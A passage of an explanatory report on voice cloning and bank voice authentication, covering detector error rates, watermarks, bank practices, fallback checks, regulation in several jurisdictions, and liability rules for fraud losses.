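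The table applies published error rates to the same million calls. The comparison is rough because the Podonos and listening tests didn't use phone calls and a vendor could change its threshold.

| Source of the error rates | Clones caught, of 100 | Genuine callers flagged, of 999,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Microsoft's detector on staged calls, in Delgado and colleagues | 76 to 88 | 9,999 | 0.8% to 0.9% |
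| Pindrop on the Podonos clips | 96 | About 62,000 | 0.2% |
| Neural Defend on the Podonos clips | 100 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| Human listeners, in Müller and Choong | 71 | About 359,000 | 0.02% |

If the bank in the example refused every flagged caller, it would turn away about 105 genuine customers for each clone it stopped. This would make sense only if the bank lost more from one successful clone than from wrongly refusing 105 customers. The ASVspoof organisers assumed a ratio of ten to one, which would make refusal a bad policy for this bank. They also assumed that 5% of attempts are spoofs. At that rate, the same detector's alarms would be right 83% of the time, and refusing flagged callers would seem reasonable. A bank that overlooked this assumption when reading the competition results could badly misjudge how often its own alarms would be right.

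An alarm is still useful. In the example, it raises the chance that a caller is a clone from one in 10,000 to about one in 106, which is a good reason to ask for more proof before making a payment. If the extra check takes a minute, checking all 10,094 flagged calls takes about 168 hours of callers' time, or less than two hours for each clone caught. Most genuine customers would then carry on with their call. The check has to use something other than voice, and preferably not knowledge questions.

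The false alarms probably wouldn't be spread evenly among customers. Someone with an unusual voice or a poor handset could trigger the detector on every call, and a bank that refused flagged callers might permanently lock that customer out of telephone banking.

A call that raises no alarm is less likely to be a clone. In the example, the chance is about one in 198,000. That figure assumes the detector catches 95% of the clones that criminals actually use. If a gang adopted a cloning program whose clones the detector missed half the time, the bank would see fewer alarms and might conclude that attacks had declined.

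### Watermarks

Spoof detectors look for traces that a cloning program leaves by accident, but the program's developer can also add a trace on purpose, called a watermark. It is usually a pattern in the sound that people can't hear but matching software can find. Google's SynthID and Meta's AudioSeal both work in roughly this way.

False alarms should be much rarer with a watermark, because the software searches for one known pattern. If the pattern encodes 32 binary digits and the software requires an exact match, an unmarked recording would match by chance about once in 4.3 billion attempts, assuming each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But phone compression may damage some digits, and the software would then have to tolerate a few errors, which makes chance matches more likely.

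Watermarking works only if the program that makes the clone adds a watermark. A company that runs a cloning service can mark everything its customers produce. But some of the programs used to make the Podonos fakes are free to download, and a person who runs a program on their own computer can use one that never adds a mark. If half of the 100 clones in the example came from services that use watermarks, the bank could find at most 50 by checking for watermarks, and fewer once criminals learned which services to avoid. It would also need software to detect each service's watermark.

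A detected watermark is therefore good evidence that speech is synthetic, but a missing one is hardly any evidence that the caller is human. A watermark also does not show that a caller is dishonest, since some customers have a legitimate reason to use a synthetic voice.

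## How have banks responded?

Several banks still verify customers by little more than their voice, and some tell customers that criminals can't copy it. Others accept a voice only alongside another check. Banks that have dropped voice checks are harder to identify, because a bank can stop enrolling customers and take down a help page without announcing it. At least one small American bank has told its customers that a familiar voice is no longer enough.

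### Banks that keep Voice ID

In May 2026, HSBC still told UK customers on its *Telephone banking* page that criminals "can't replicate your voice", nine years after a reporter's twin had got past the bank's voice check. HSBC is more cautious in the United Arab Emirates, where it tells customers in its *Voice ID FAQs* that an impostor would find it "extremely difficult" to get through by imitating a voice.

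An HSBC caller in the Emirates has three chances to pass before the system transfers them to an employee, and the bank suspends the service after several failures in a row. These limits are much stricter than what the BBC found in Britain in 2017, when a researcher could still try again after failing 20 times. But the software accepts slight variations on the passphrase to accommodate different accents, so the words themselves add little security. A caller who passes can use the same services as one who enters a PIN.

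In May 2026 the *Security Center* of TD Bank, in the United States, listed enrolment in TD VoicePrint, a passive voice check, among the steps customers should take to protect themselves from fraud. TD assures them that a voiceprint isn't "something that can be stolen". Even if that is true, a criminal with a cloned voice doesn't need the stored voiceprint.

TD was one of the six banks that received Sherrod Brown's letter in 2023. The Senate Banking Committee published the version addressed to TD, in which the senators complained that institutions were marketing voice authentication as safe without telling customers about the risks. Three years later, TD's page still didn't mention cloning.

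Two Swiss banks keep voice checks mainly to save time. Callers who have given PostFinance a voiceprint no longer have to answer questions about themselves or their account, according to its *Authentication with voice recognition*. Migros Bank (2025), which took 785,000 calls in 2024, said it wanted to improve efficiency and customers' experience. It asks for consent first, and fewer than ten callers a week refuse. The FDPIC (2025), Switzerland's data protection commissioner, ordered PostFinance to obtain express consent and delete voiceprints made without it, and PostFinance appealed. The dispute is about privacy and does not address whether a cloned voice could pass the check.

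Some institutions have only recently decided to adopt voice checks. Bank of Ireland included them in a €34 million upgrade of its phone and customer records systems, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union, a small American lender, promised its members in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* that voice checks would replace passwords and security questions from the beginning of 2026.

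### Voice as one check among several

Santander's British customers can identify themselves by calling from a registered phone and repeating a phrase. FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever* reports that this combination replaced the ID and security numbers they used to key in. If the bank can reliably tell which phone a call comes from, it is checking two different authentication factors, the phone and the voice.

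HSBC also combines Voice ID with further security controls for its business customers in Hong Kong, partly to meet the local regulator's requirement for more than one authentication factor, according to the bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Halifax treats voice recognition as one of several ways to identify a customer, and doesn't offer it to everyone. In *DRN-6253088*, a 2026 Financial Ombudsman Service decision, a customer complained that Halifax had refused to enrol him and wouldn't explain why. The ombudsman found this fair, since voice recognition doesn't suit every customer and a bank may keep its security methods private. That secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents customers from judging how much their bank relies on their voice.

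American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes the same approach in the United States in mid-2025. Stearns Bank combined biometrics at login with other authentication factors and warning signs such as a change of device. Its director of digital banking, Adam Gill, argued for adding layers instead of abandoning biometrics. Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, said banks were pairing voice with a PIN or a security question. A PIN is the better choice, because criminals can buy the answers to many security questions.

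American Banker also surveyed 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in March and April 2025. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing for attacks, and 20% had no formal plan. The survey covered all kinds of deepfakes, including video, so we can't tell how many of these institutions had changed their telephone checks. Banks in Italy explained their countermeasures against cloned voices in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026), published on 20 October, less than a month after the Fideuram loss became public.

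### Restrictions and withdrawals

On 4 September 2026 Community First Bank, a small American bank, told customers that recognising a voice was no longer a safe way to identify a caller. In *Your Voice Is Unique. Your Security Code Adds Another Layer of Protection* (2026), the bank announced that callers would have to give a code before staff discussed their accounts. The announcement seems to concern employees who know their customers' voices, and it doesn't mention voiceprints or speaker verification.

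The code is a word or phrase set when the customer opens the account, and anyone without one has to visit a branch. Community First has therefore returned to checking something the customer knows, the method other banks introduced Voice ID to replace. A private code is still better than a date of birth, because data brokers don't sell it. But customers can forget it, and a criminal who tricks someone into revealing it can use it until the bank changes it.

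Some banks may have had to change because their supplier left the market, as Amazon and Google have. A specialist told CX Today that Microsoft had officially stopped selling Gatekeeper in July 2024, although companies were still buying it. CX Today attributes these exits to the market's small size, which it says is partly due to costs and privacy law.

Microsoft has since returned with a new product. Its call-centre software was due to offer voice authentication from 15 September 2026, whether the customer speaks to an employee or to the company's own AI agent, according to *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026). The departures are therefore poor evidence that the industry thinks cloning has made voice checks useless.

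### The case for keeping voice checks

The best argument for Voice ID is that security questions, the usual alternative, are worse. Criminals can buy or guess the answers, and customers forget them. The Social Security Administration, which pays US government pensions, said in *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) that asking callers identifying questions was no longer enough to prevent fraud. About 40% of its direct deposit fraud was associated with someone phoning to change the bank details.

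A voice check also makes a criminal do extra work for each customer. It can catch a fraudster who knows the answer to every security question, if they call in their own voice and the bank has heard it before. A bank that dropped Voice ID and went back to security questions might well suffer more fraud, even if some clones had been getting through. This is a reason to prefer Voice ID to questions, but not to rely on a voice alone when the bank could ask for something stronger.

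### HSBC's £249 million

The best-known figures in favour of Voice ID come from HSBC UK (2021). In May of that year, the bank announced that the system had prevented almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in the past year, and that the rate of attempted fraud had fallen by 50%. The bank also said the system had identified over 43,000 fraudulent calls and protected more than £981 million since its launch.

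HSBC did not explain how it counts prevented fraud. It could add up the payments that blocked callers requested, or all the money in the accounts they tried to enter. The second method would give a much larger total, because few criminals manage to empty an account.

HSBC's totals work out at about £22,800 per call. *APP fraud and mobile banking fraud increased in 2021* gives UK-wide telephone banking losses of £15.5 million from just over 4,600 cases that year, or about £3,400 per case. HSBC's figure is nearly seven times as high. Its customers may have been richer than average or the criminals more ambitious, but we would also expect this gap if the bank had counted whole account balances.

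The annual figure is surprisingly large too. The same article reports that losses in 2021 were 4% lower than in 2020, which puts the 2020 total for all UK banks at about £16 million. HSBC alone therefore claimed to have prevented about 15 times as much telephone fraud as the whole industry suffered. A good check stops more fraud than it misses, but across all unauthorised fraud in 2020 the industry prevented only about twice as much as it lost (£1.6 billion against £784 million, according to UK Finance).

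It is also unclear what fell by 50%. HSBC variously described it as telephone banking fraud, the rate of attempts and reported fraud. Attempts can fall even if the check is no better at stopping them. Recorded attempts may also fall if the check gets worse at recognising impostors, because the bank doesn't notice the successful ones until customers complain.

The amount of fraud prevented also fell. *HSBC report 50% drop in telephone banking fraud* gives £395 million for 2019, so the 2020 figure was 37% lower. This measure can't show whether Voice ID works, because HSBC could present a rise as proof that the system was catching more criminals or a fall as proof that it was deterring them.

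Much else changed in 2020. HSBC noted that the pandemic had moved customers to online and mobile banking, and the bank was directing general queries to chat. Criminals also changed their methods. UK Finance's *Fraud the facts behind the figures* reports that card and cheque fraud fell that year, while remote banking fraud and authorised payment fraud rose. Telephone banking fraud cases then fell by 38% across the UK in 2021, so HSBC was not the only bank to see a decline. However, other banks were also using voice checks by then.

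HSBC's announcement does not compare fraud losses over the same period among similar customers with and without Voice ID. A fair test would make that comparison and allow for the possibility that careful customers are more likely to enrol.

The 2021 figures also predate cheap cloning. Most of the impostors HSBC caught were presumably speaking in their own voices, so the bank could catch them either because they didn't sound like the customer or because they matched a voice in its library of known fraudsters. A good clone weakens both defences. The figures are therefore some evidence that Voice ID stops ordinary impostors, who may still make most fraudulent calls, but they can't show how it performs against clones.

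More recent British figures don't suggest that criminals are using cloned voices to empty accounts on a large scale. UK Finance (2026) reports that losses from remote banking fraud, which includes telephone banking, fell by 27% in 2025 to £104.4 million. Cases rose by 11%, mainly because of mobile banking fraud.

### The case for dropping them

The most quoted critic of voiceprint authentication is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections* (2025), he told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on 22 July 2025 that he was terrified that some financial institutions apparently still accepted it. He called this "a crazy thing to still be doing", said AI had "fully defeated" it, and expected a serious fraud crisis. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, replied that they might consider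 partnering on the problem.

Altman was repeating his company's advice. In 2024, in an announcement about its own voice-cloning program, OpenAI recommended that banks phase out voice authentication for access to accounts. OpenAI has good reason to know what such software can do, but it also makes and sells voice models. Its advice may still be right, though it leaves banks to pay for a problem that companies like OpenAI helped create.

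Altman's phrase "fully defeated" fairly describes a check that relies on voice alone if it means that a bank can no longer assume an impostor will fail, but it goes too far as a claim about success rates. The Chinese bank's app that Wang and colleagues tested rejected more than half of their clones, though it accepted at least one for most of the volunteers. PYMNTS reports no test or case that Altman offered in support. It cites the Arup fraud as a real example of what he described, but that fraud did not involve a bank's voice check.

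FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about security threats, makes a narrower claim in *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024). It warns that voice authentication "without additional measures" lets a fraudster with voice samples and stolen personal details make transfers. The warning is sensible, but its example is Stern's test at Chase. She didn't try to transfer anything, so the test supports only the first step, getting past the voice check.

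Forrest (2024), in *Challenges in voice biometrics*, argues that banks should identify customers by face instead of voice. A bank can compare a new customer's face with the photograph on an official document, but it has no trusted recording of the customer's voice. This is an advantage when someone opens an account, but less of one when an existing customer calls. Forrest is the technology chief of iProov, which sells face recognition. He acknowledges that criminals attack face checks with synthetic video.

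The critics' strongest point, in my view of the evidence, doesn't depend on any success rate.

A bank can replace a stolen PIN within minutes, but it can't give a customer a new voice after a criminal has copied the old one. Customers also can't keep their voices secret, because everyone they talk to hears them.

### "Guessed or imitated"

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has nevertheless accepted a version of the banks' claim. In *DRN-5929733*, from early 2026, ombudsman Susan Webb rejected a complaint from Mr N, a customer of HSBC's first direct who had failed its voice check. He thought the system struggled with regional accents and said he had never agreed to its use. Webb found it fair for the bank to rely on Voice ID, which she said "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN".

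Webb's statement is false if read literally. Nobody can guess a voice, as Webb said, but people can imitate one. The BBC reporter's twin did so on HSBC's own system in 2017, and cloned voices later passed the checks at Lloyds, Chase, Santander and Halifax. On a generous reading, Webb meant only that a voice is harder to steal than a PIN, which may still be true for most customers and most criminals.

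Cloning was not at issue in the case, and the outcome didn't depend on that sentence. Mr N appeared to have failed the check once, on a poor line. An employee tried to help by asking him questions, but he doubted they were genuine and didn't answer. He ended the call before the employee could transfer him to a colleague. Webb also relied on a confidential explanation from the bank. The wording would matter much more if a customer denied making a call and the bank's main evidence was a voice match.

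### What could replace a voice check?

HSBC already offers its UK customers an alternative to voice recognition. During a call, an employee or the automated system sends a request to the customer's banking app, and the customer logs on and confirms or rejects it. Even a perfect voice clone won't get a criminal past this check without access to the app. But a criminal who phones the customer posing as the bank may persuade them to press "confirm". The request offers more protection if it states exactly what the customer is approving.

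App confirmation has an advantage over one-time codes because customers can read a code out to a criminal. UK Finance lists stolen codes among the methods fraudsters used in 2025. In November 2026, HSBC Malaysia was due to start replacing six-digit codes with app notifications for approving online transactions, according to RinggitPlus' *HSBC Malaysia Changes How You Log In And Approve Transactions From October* (2026). The bank also added the customer's date of birth to the login, which will do little to stop anyone who has bought stolen personal details.

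A passkey gives stronger protection against fake websites. The customer's device creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps one private and gives the other to the bank. At login the bank sends a random number, the customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The bank checks the signature with the other key. The customer has no code to read out, and the device won't use the key on a website with a different address.

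A caller can't speak a passkey over the phone, so the bank has to connect the call to its app or website. Passkeys also don't stop a customer from logging in and making a payment that a criminal has talked them into. A criminal who can persuade the bank to register a new device can get their own passkey.

Both methods exclude people without a suitable device, including customers who are phoning because they have lost theirs. In New Zealand, an older customer complained about a bank's move to app-based authentication. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank’s authentication change did not discriminate against older customers* (2025) found the change fair, partly because people who couldn't use the app could still use the phone or visit a branch.

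Call-backs need only an ordinary phone. The bank hangs up and rings the number it has on file for the customer. This stops a criminal who has only faked the caller ID, but not one who has taken over the customer's number or already persuaded the bank to change it. Many customers also won't pick up; the ABA Banking Journal (2026) cites surveys in which roughly 85% of consumers said they no longer answer unknown numbers. Those who do answer have to decide whether the caller is really their bank, and criminals already exploit that uncertainty.

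The same method can protect companies from a fake boss. Molesini, the Fideuram chairman, could have rung Messina on the number he already had, which would probably have exposed the fraud however good the imitation of the lawyer was.

A payment delay can work even when the bank doesn't recognise the criminal. The bank holds a suspicious payment for a few hours or days, which gives the customer or bank staff time to notice the fraud. At Fideuram, all the money still missing had left in the two days before the alarm was raised, so a two-day hold on those payments could have saved about €39.5 million. In Kolkata, the victim discovered the fraud when he contacted his real acquaintance after paying, so a short hold might have let him cancel.

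Delays don't protect private information, such as a balance that a caller hears over the phone. They also fail if the customer still believes the criminal when the delay ends. Most of the inconvenience falls on genuine customers, particularly those who need to pay a deposit or help a relative the same day. A bank can reduce this inconvenience by delaying only large payments to new recipients, but criminals may then send smaller ones.

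### Why a weak fallback undoes a strong check

Every bank needs a fallback for customers who can't pass its main check. If the fallback is easier to pass, a criminal can get to it by failing the main check on purpose or claiming to have lost their phone.

Suppose a bank sends every caller who fails the main check to a second one. If m is an impostor's chance of passing the main check and q the chance of passing the fallback after failing the main one, the chance of getting in is

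P = m + (1 − m)q

The table uses invented figures, except that 25% is roughly the lowest rate at which fraudsters passed security questions in Pindrop's three case studies.

| Impostors who pass the main check | Impostors who pass the fallback | Impostors who get in |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 26% |
| 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 50% | 2% | 51% |

If callers who fail the main check can still get in by answering questions, even a perfect main check barely helps. Replacing the questions with a stronger fallback cuts the share of impostors who get in from 26% to 3%. But if the voice check accepts half of all clones, a strong fallback won't stop those callers, because they never reach it.

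HSBC's fallback, the security questions it asks when Voice ID fails, has this weakness. The Canadian bank Tangerine instead uses voice as the fallback, confirming a caller's identity by voiceprint if they have trouble logging in, according to its *Biometrics and your privacy*. A criminal may then need to beat only the voice check, however secure the normal login is.

Requests to change a phone number or reset a security code need the same care, because they determine who can pass the next check. In the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man, HSBC requires customers to visit a branch with photo identification if they don't know their security number and can't answer the bank's questions. This makes fraud harder for a distant criminal, but it is also difficult for customers who are housebound or live far from a branch. A bank could instead let callers who use a fallback check hear their balance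 but not add a new recipient or change their contact details. It could also delay payments after a reset and send a warning to the customer's old phone number.

Stricter questions are a poor compromise. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) describes how Georgia, an older New Zealander and longtime customer of her bank, phoned in August 2025 to discuss her statements and couldn't pass its four-question check. She lost access to online banking as a result, and said the call had made her feel like a scammer.

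## What do regulators require, and who bears the loss?

Bank regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union all allow voice checks. The clearest ban, in the United States, applies to government agencies rather than banks. Banks have to follow broader rules about how many authentication factors to use, and laws that decide who pays when a check fails. Who pays depends mainly on who gave the payment order. If a criminal gave it in a cloned voice, the bank usually has to refund the customer. If a cloned voice persuaded the customer to give it, she often bears the loss, though Britain is a large exception.

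### The ban that doesn't bind banks

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (July 2025) state the rule for US agencies: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The capitals mark a strict prohibition, not advice. The guidelines cover people who log in to the federal government's online services. Companies may adopt them voluntarily, so a bank that recognises callers by voice isn't breaking any NIST rule.

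The ban may still affect some banks through their suppliers. The Kantara Initiative, a private body that certifies identity services, has published criteria based on the new guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

NIST doesn't explain why it singled out voice. It gives five reasons for limiting biometrics in general, and all of them apply to voices. The false acceptance rate doesn't account for deliberate impersonation. A biometric match is probabilistic, whereas a password is either right or wrong. Few systems can cancel a stolen biometric and issue a new one. Biometric traits such as faces and fingerprints aren't secret. Storing them centrally also creates a privacy risk.

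These reasons apply to faces too, but NIST lets agencies use face recognition if they also run a spoof detector. It gives them no such option for voices. Perhaps NIST thought spoof detectors for speech were too unreliable, but that is a guess. In comments on NIST's draft guidelines, EPIC, an American privacy group, had said that AI was making both face and voice checks easier to spoof.

Even without the ban, a typical Voice ID service would break several other NIST rules. An agency may use a biometric only together with a physical device, such as a phone or a security key. If it compares biometrics on its own computers, as banks do with voiceprints, it must first authenticate the sensor or device the sample comes from, and protect the connection. A bank can't do that over an ordinary telephone call. NIST prefers comparison on the user's device, because an attack on a central system can reach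 many accounts.

The guidelines also restrict the alternatives to voice recognition. Security questions aren't on NIST's list of acceptable secrets. An agency may send codes over the telephone network only if it offers another method, warns users of the risk and plans for when NIST withdraws its permission. A plain "confirm" button in an app, which is how HSBC describes its alternative to Voice ID, probably wouldn't qualify either. NIST wants the user to transfer a code between the two channels, because people who receive repeated approval requests sometimes accept one to make them stop.

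### American guidance, letters and warnings

In August 2021 the FFIEC replaced its 2011 advice on authentication with guidance that covers call centres as well as internet banking. The FFIEC considers a single factor inadequate for high-risk transactions and high-risk users, and recommends multi-factor authentication or controls of equal strength. An account number and a voice match wouldn't meet this standard, because together they count as only one factor. But each bank assesses which of its transactions are high-risk, and could decide that hearing a balance isn't one of them. Examiners use the guidance to judge a bank's controls, but it doesn't forbid voice checks.

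Of the regulators, New York's Department of Financial Services has come closest to telling banks to give up voice authentication. In a letter of 16 October 2024 about the risks of AI, it advised the firms it regulates to avoid authenticating people by text message, voice or video. It suggested methods that a deepfake can't imitate, such as digital certificates and physical security keys. The letter is guidance, however, and states that it creates no new requirements.

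The regulation behind the letter is law, though. Since November 2025 it has required multi-factor authentication for anyone who accesses a regulated firm's information systems, and the department counts customers among them. It is less clear that a customer who asks an employee for her balance is "accessing" a system. The department doesn't supervise nationally chartered banks, so its advice doesn't bind Chase, whose voice check accepted Stern's clone.

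FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, issued a warning on 13 November 2024, mostly about fake identity documents that criminals use to open accounts. It suggested that banks check suspicious customers by live audio or video, but acknowledged that some criminals can fake these too. Four weeks earlier, another authority had advised banks in New York to avoid voice and video. The two pieces of advice can be reconciled, since a live conversation may expose a clumsy fake without being good enough to authenticate anyone, but neither document explains this.

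FinCEN also asked banks to label suspicious activity reports that involve deepfakes, so it may have a better count of these cases than any published total.

Few binding rules have followed. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators asked the public for ideas about payment fraud. A year later the House Financial Services Committee advanced a package of bills to give banks more flexibility in fighting it, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026). Committee members had clashed over whether federal standards should replace state ones. The bills would still need to pass both chambers.

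Senator Sherrod Brown's letters to six banks in May 2023 had no legal force. He asked how often the banks reviewed the performance and security of their voice software, whether they used customers' recordings to train it and how they protected those recordings. He gave them until 18 May to answer. Biometric Update pointed out that he didn't mention spoof detectors, so the banks could answer every question without revealing whether they had one. The senators' joint letter that July made clear that the replies hadn't satisfied him.

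### Does a voice count as a factor in Europe?

EU law requires two authentication factors for online access to an account and for electronic payments, a rule known as strong customer authentication. Britain kept the requirement after it left the EU. The factors must normally be of different types, so a voice could count as one but not both.

The European Banking Authority, which drafts the technical standards for this rule, said in a 2019 opinion that voice recognition could be a factor. Each system must still meet the standards, which are law and require a very low probability of accepting someone other than the customer. If clones count as attempts by someone else, as they surely should, many voice checks would have difficulty meeting that requirement. The Chinese bank's app that Wang and colleagues tested accepted 45% of the clones from one program.

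The EU is about to replace these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. The agreed text, issued by the Council of the European Union (2026), keeps the two-factor requirement and doesn't mention voice where it explains bodily factors. It would relax the current rules by letting a bank use two bodily factors, such as voice and face, if the bank shows its national regulator that they are independent and that security stays high. NIST's guidelines, by contrast, require a physical device.

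European law is loosest on orders placed by telephone, the channel for which banks introduced Voice ID. Strong customer authentication generally doesn't apply to these orders today, and the new text continues to exclude them. The bank only has to carry out security checks that allow "a form of authentication". A voice match alone could presumably satisfy that, although the EBA still has to write the detailed standards.

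Some of the new provisions would limit what an impostor could do after passing the bank's checks. A customer who raises her spending limit remotely would need two authentication factors, and the higher limit would take effect after four hours unless she had changed or switched off the delay. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) takes "remotely" to include a request by phone. The same delay would apply when someone activates the bank's app on a new device, and the bank would have to notify the customer through more than one channel. The text also forbids banks to make authentication depend on a smartphone unless the customer has agreed to app-only banking, so they could not move everyone to an app.

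None of this is law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the 27 EU governments approved the text unanimously on 29 October 2026. A committee of the European Parliament backed it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before the autumn of 2028.

### Singapore

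The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published an information paper on deepfakes in 2025. The paper treats attacks on biometric checks as one of the main risks to financial firms, alongside impersonation and false information. It is advisory and doesn't prohibit voice checks.

Since December 2024, Singapore has also divided responsibility for some losses between banks, telephone companies and customers. The scheme covers customers who type their details into a fake website. It excludes people who make a payment themselves or give their details away in a phone call, so it would not cover most frauds that use a cloned voice.

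### One cloned voice, two frauds

The law distinguishes between two frauds that can use the same voice-cloning software and take the same amount of money. If a criminal clones a customer's voice, phones her bank, passes its voice check and orders a transfer without her knowledge, the law treats the payment as unauthorised. If he clones her son's voice, phones her and convinces her that her son is in trouble, and she makes the transfer herself, the law treats it as authorised.

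| Where she banks | Clone of the customer fools the bank | Clone of her son fools the customer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The bank usually refunds all but a small sum, with a possible exception for telephone orders | No federal right to a refund |
| United Kingdom | The bank refunds all but £35 at most | The banks refund at least £19,900 |
| EU, current rules | The bank refunds all but €50 at most | No general EU right to a refund |
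| EU, new regulation | As now, but the bank may investigate first if it suspects gross negligence | A refund only if the bank failed to act on signs of fraud |

#### United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its rules, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. When a criminal uses a lost or stolen card or code, the customer is liable for at most $50 if she reports the loss or theft within two business days of discovering it, and at most $500 after that. She can lose more if she ignores a statement for over 60 days and further transfers follow. The bank can't increase her liability by arguing that she was careless.

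But Regulation E doesn't cover a one-off transfer that a consumer orders in a telephone conversation with the bank, outside a written plan for regular transfers. The customer could argue that an impostor's call isn't a conversation with the consumer. If the bank won, state commercial law would normally decide who bears the loss. Under that law, too, the bank starts out liable for a payment the customer didn't authorise. It can shift the loss to her if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. She can still avoid the loss by proving that the criminal didn't obtain his access through her or a source she controlled.

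A court would then have to decide whether a voice check is commercially reasonable. NIST's ban and New York's letter don't bind most banks, but a customer's lawyer would cite both.

Regulation E doesn't help her in the second fraud because she ordered the transfer herself. Since 2023, the payment network Zelle has required its member banks to repay victims of some impostors, mainly those posing as a bank, government agency or company. A scam by someone posing as her son wouldn't obviously qualify.

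#### United Kingdom

British law requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. The customer may have to bear the first £35, and she bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent with her security details. She generally has 13 months to report the payment.

British customers are far better protected than American ones against the second fraud. Rules from the Payment Systems Regulator took effect on 7 October 2024 and cover up to £85,000 per claim. The customer's bank refunds her, normally within five business days, and recovers half from the bank that received the money. Her bank may deduct up to £100 from the refund, so she would get back at least £19,900 in the example.

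This protection covers only bank transfers within the United Kingdom, so it would not cover a customer who sent the money abroad, as the British energy firm did in 2019. It is limited to consumers, very small businesses and small charities. The bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent in ignoring its warnings or withholding information, unless the customer was vulnerable to the fraud.

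#### European Union

In the EU, too, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) summarises a ruling of 15 October that makes this duty stricter than many banks had assumed. A Polish customer selling something online had entered her login details on a copy of her bank's website, and a criminal took about €700. The bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court held that the bank had to refund her first and could then try to recover the money from her, but would have to prove gross negligence. A bank may withhold a refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities.

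Many Belgian banks had been examining negligence before they refunded customers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court says banks must refund phishing victims before proving negligence* (2026). The new regulation would largely allow them to do so again. A bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence could take up to 15 business days to investigate, and then refuse the refund. Customers may benefit fully from the court's ruling for only about two years.

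A cloned voice should make gross negligence hard to prove. The law expects a customer to take reasonable steps to keep her security credentials safe, but she can't keep her voice from the people she talks to. The bank would have a better case if she had also given away a PIN. She probably wouldn't owe the €50 either, because it doesn't apply when she couldn't have detected the theft before the payment, and people seldom know that someone has copied their voice.

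The new regulation adds a narrow right to a refund for authorised payments. The fraudster must have posed as the customer's own bank and used a channel that appears to belong to it, such as a faked caller number. The customer must report the fraud to the bank without undue delay and to the police. The refund would cover a call from what looks like the bank's number in the cloned voice of the customer's account manager, but not a call from someone imitating the customer's son.

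She would have one other way to avoid the loss. If the bank has objective reasons to suspect fraud, it must suspend the payment, and if it doesn't, the customer doesn't bear the loss. The bank would have to prove that it had complied. A first transfer of 20,000 to an unknown account might well count as suspicious, but a smaller one to a plausible recipient might not. This duty could protect more people deceived by a relative's cloned voice than the more widely discussed refund right.

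### Who has to prove who called?

The customer in the first fraud gets her refund only if the bank accepts that she didn't make the call. The bank's records contain a successful voice match in her name. But under current EU and British law, and under the new EU text, the bank must prove that she authorised the payment, and a record of successful authentication isn't necessarily enough.

"Not necessarily" leaves room for dispute. A bank might add that the call came from the customer's registered phone, or that she had paid the same recipient before. The decision would depend largely on how seriously the person making it takes the possibility of a clone. A British ombudsman wrote in early 2026 that a voice can't be imitated. The new EU text helps the customer a little by requiring the bank to ask her what happened before it reaches a conclusion. The bank also can't treat her silence as proof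 or expect her to supply information she couldn't reasonably have, and few customers could say how a stranger obtained a recording of their voice.

In the United States, the bank also initially bears the burden of proof in a dispute with a consumer if Regulation E applies. In any country, a bank that keeps the audio of disputed calls and tests it for synthetic speech would have much better evidence than a similarity score.

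### What the bank stands to lose

A bank has more reason to prevent a fraud when it pays for it. Suppose 200 frauds of one kind cost 10,000 each a year, and a new control would stop half of them. If N is the number of frauds, L the average loss, r the share prevented and s the share of each loss that the bank bears, the control saves the bank

V = N × L × r × s

a year. With these invented figures the control prevents losses of one million, and the bank's saving depends on s. For unauthorised payments s is close to 1, and it makes financial sense to spend up to a million a year on the control. For authorised payments in Britain, s is about a half for the customer's bank, so the saving is around £500,000. In the United States s is usually near zero. An American bank may still act, because victims complain and close their accounts, but the refund rules give it little reason to.

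Payment fraud cost people and payment firms in Ireland €112.7 million in 2025, and customers bore €84 million of that, or three quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). These figures cover every kind of payment fraud and don't show how much of the loss involved cloned voices.

On this reasoning, banks should already be fixing their voice checks, since they pay for the resulting thefts. That may partly explain why a voice match alone so rarely lets a caller move money. But under these rules the bank loses nothing when someone uses a clone only to get information. Cox used his to get his balance and recent transactions from Lloyds. If a criminal used the same access to pose as the bank and talk the customer into a transfer, the law would classify the payment as authorised. An American customer would probably bear the loss,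 unless her payment network's rules covered it. In Britain the sending and receiving banks would share it. Under the new EU regulation, the customer's own bank would have to refund it if the call seemed to come from the bank's number.

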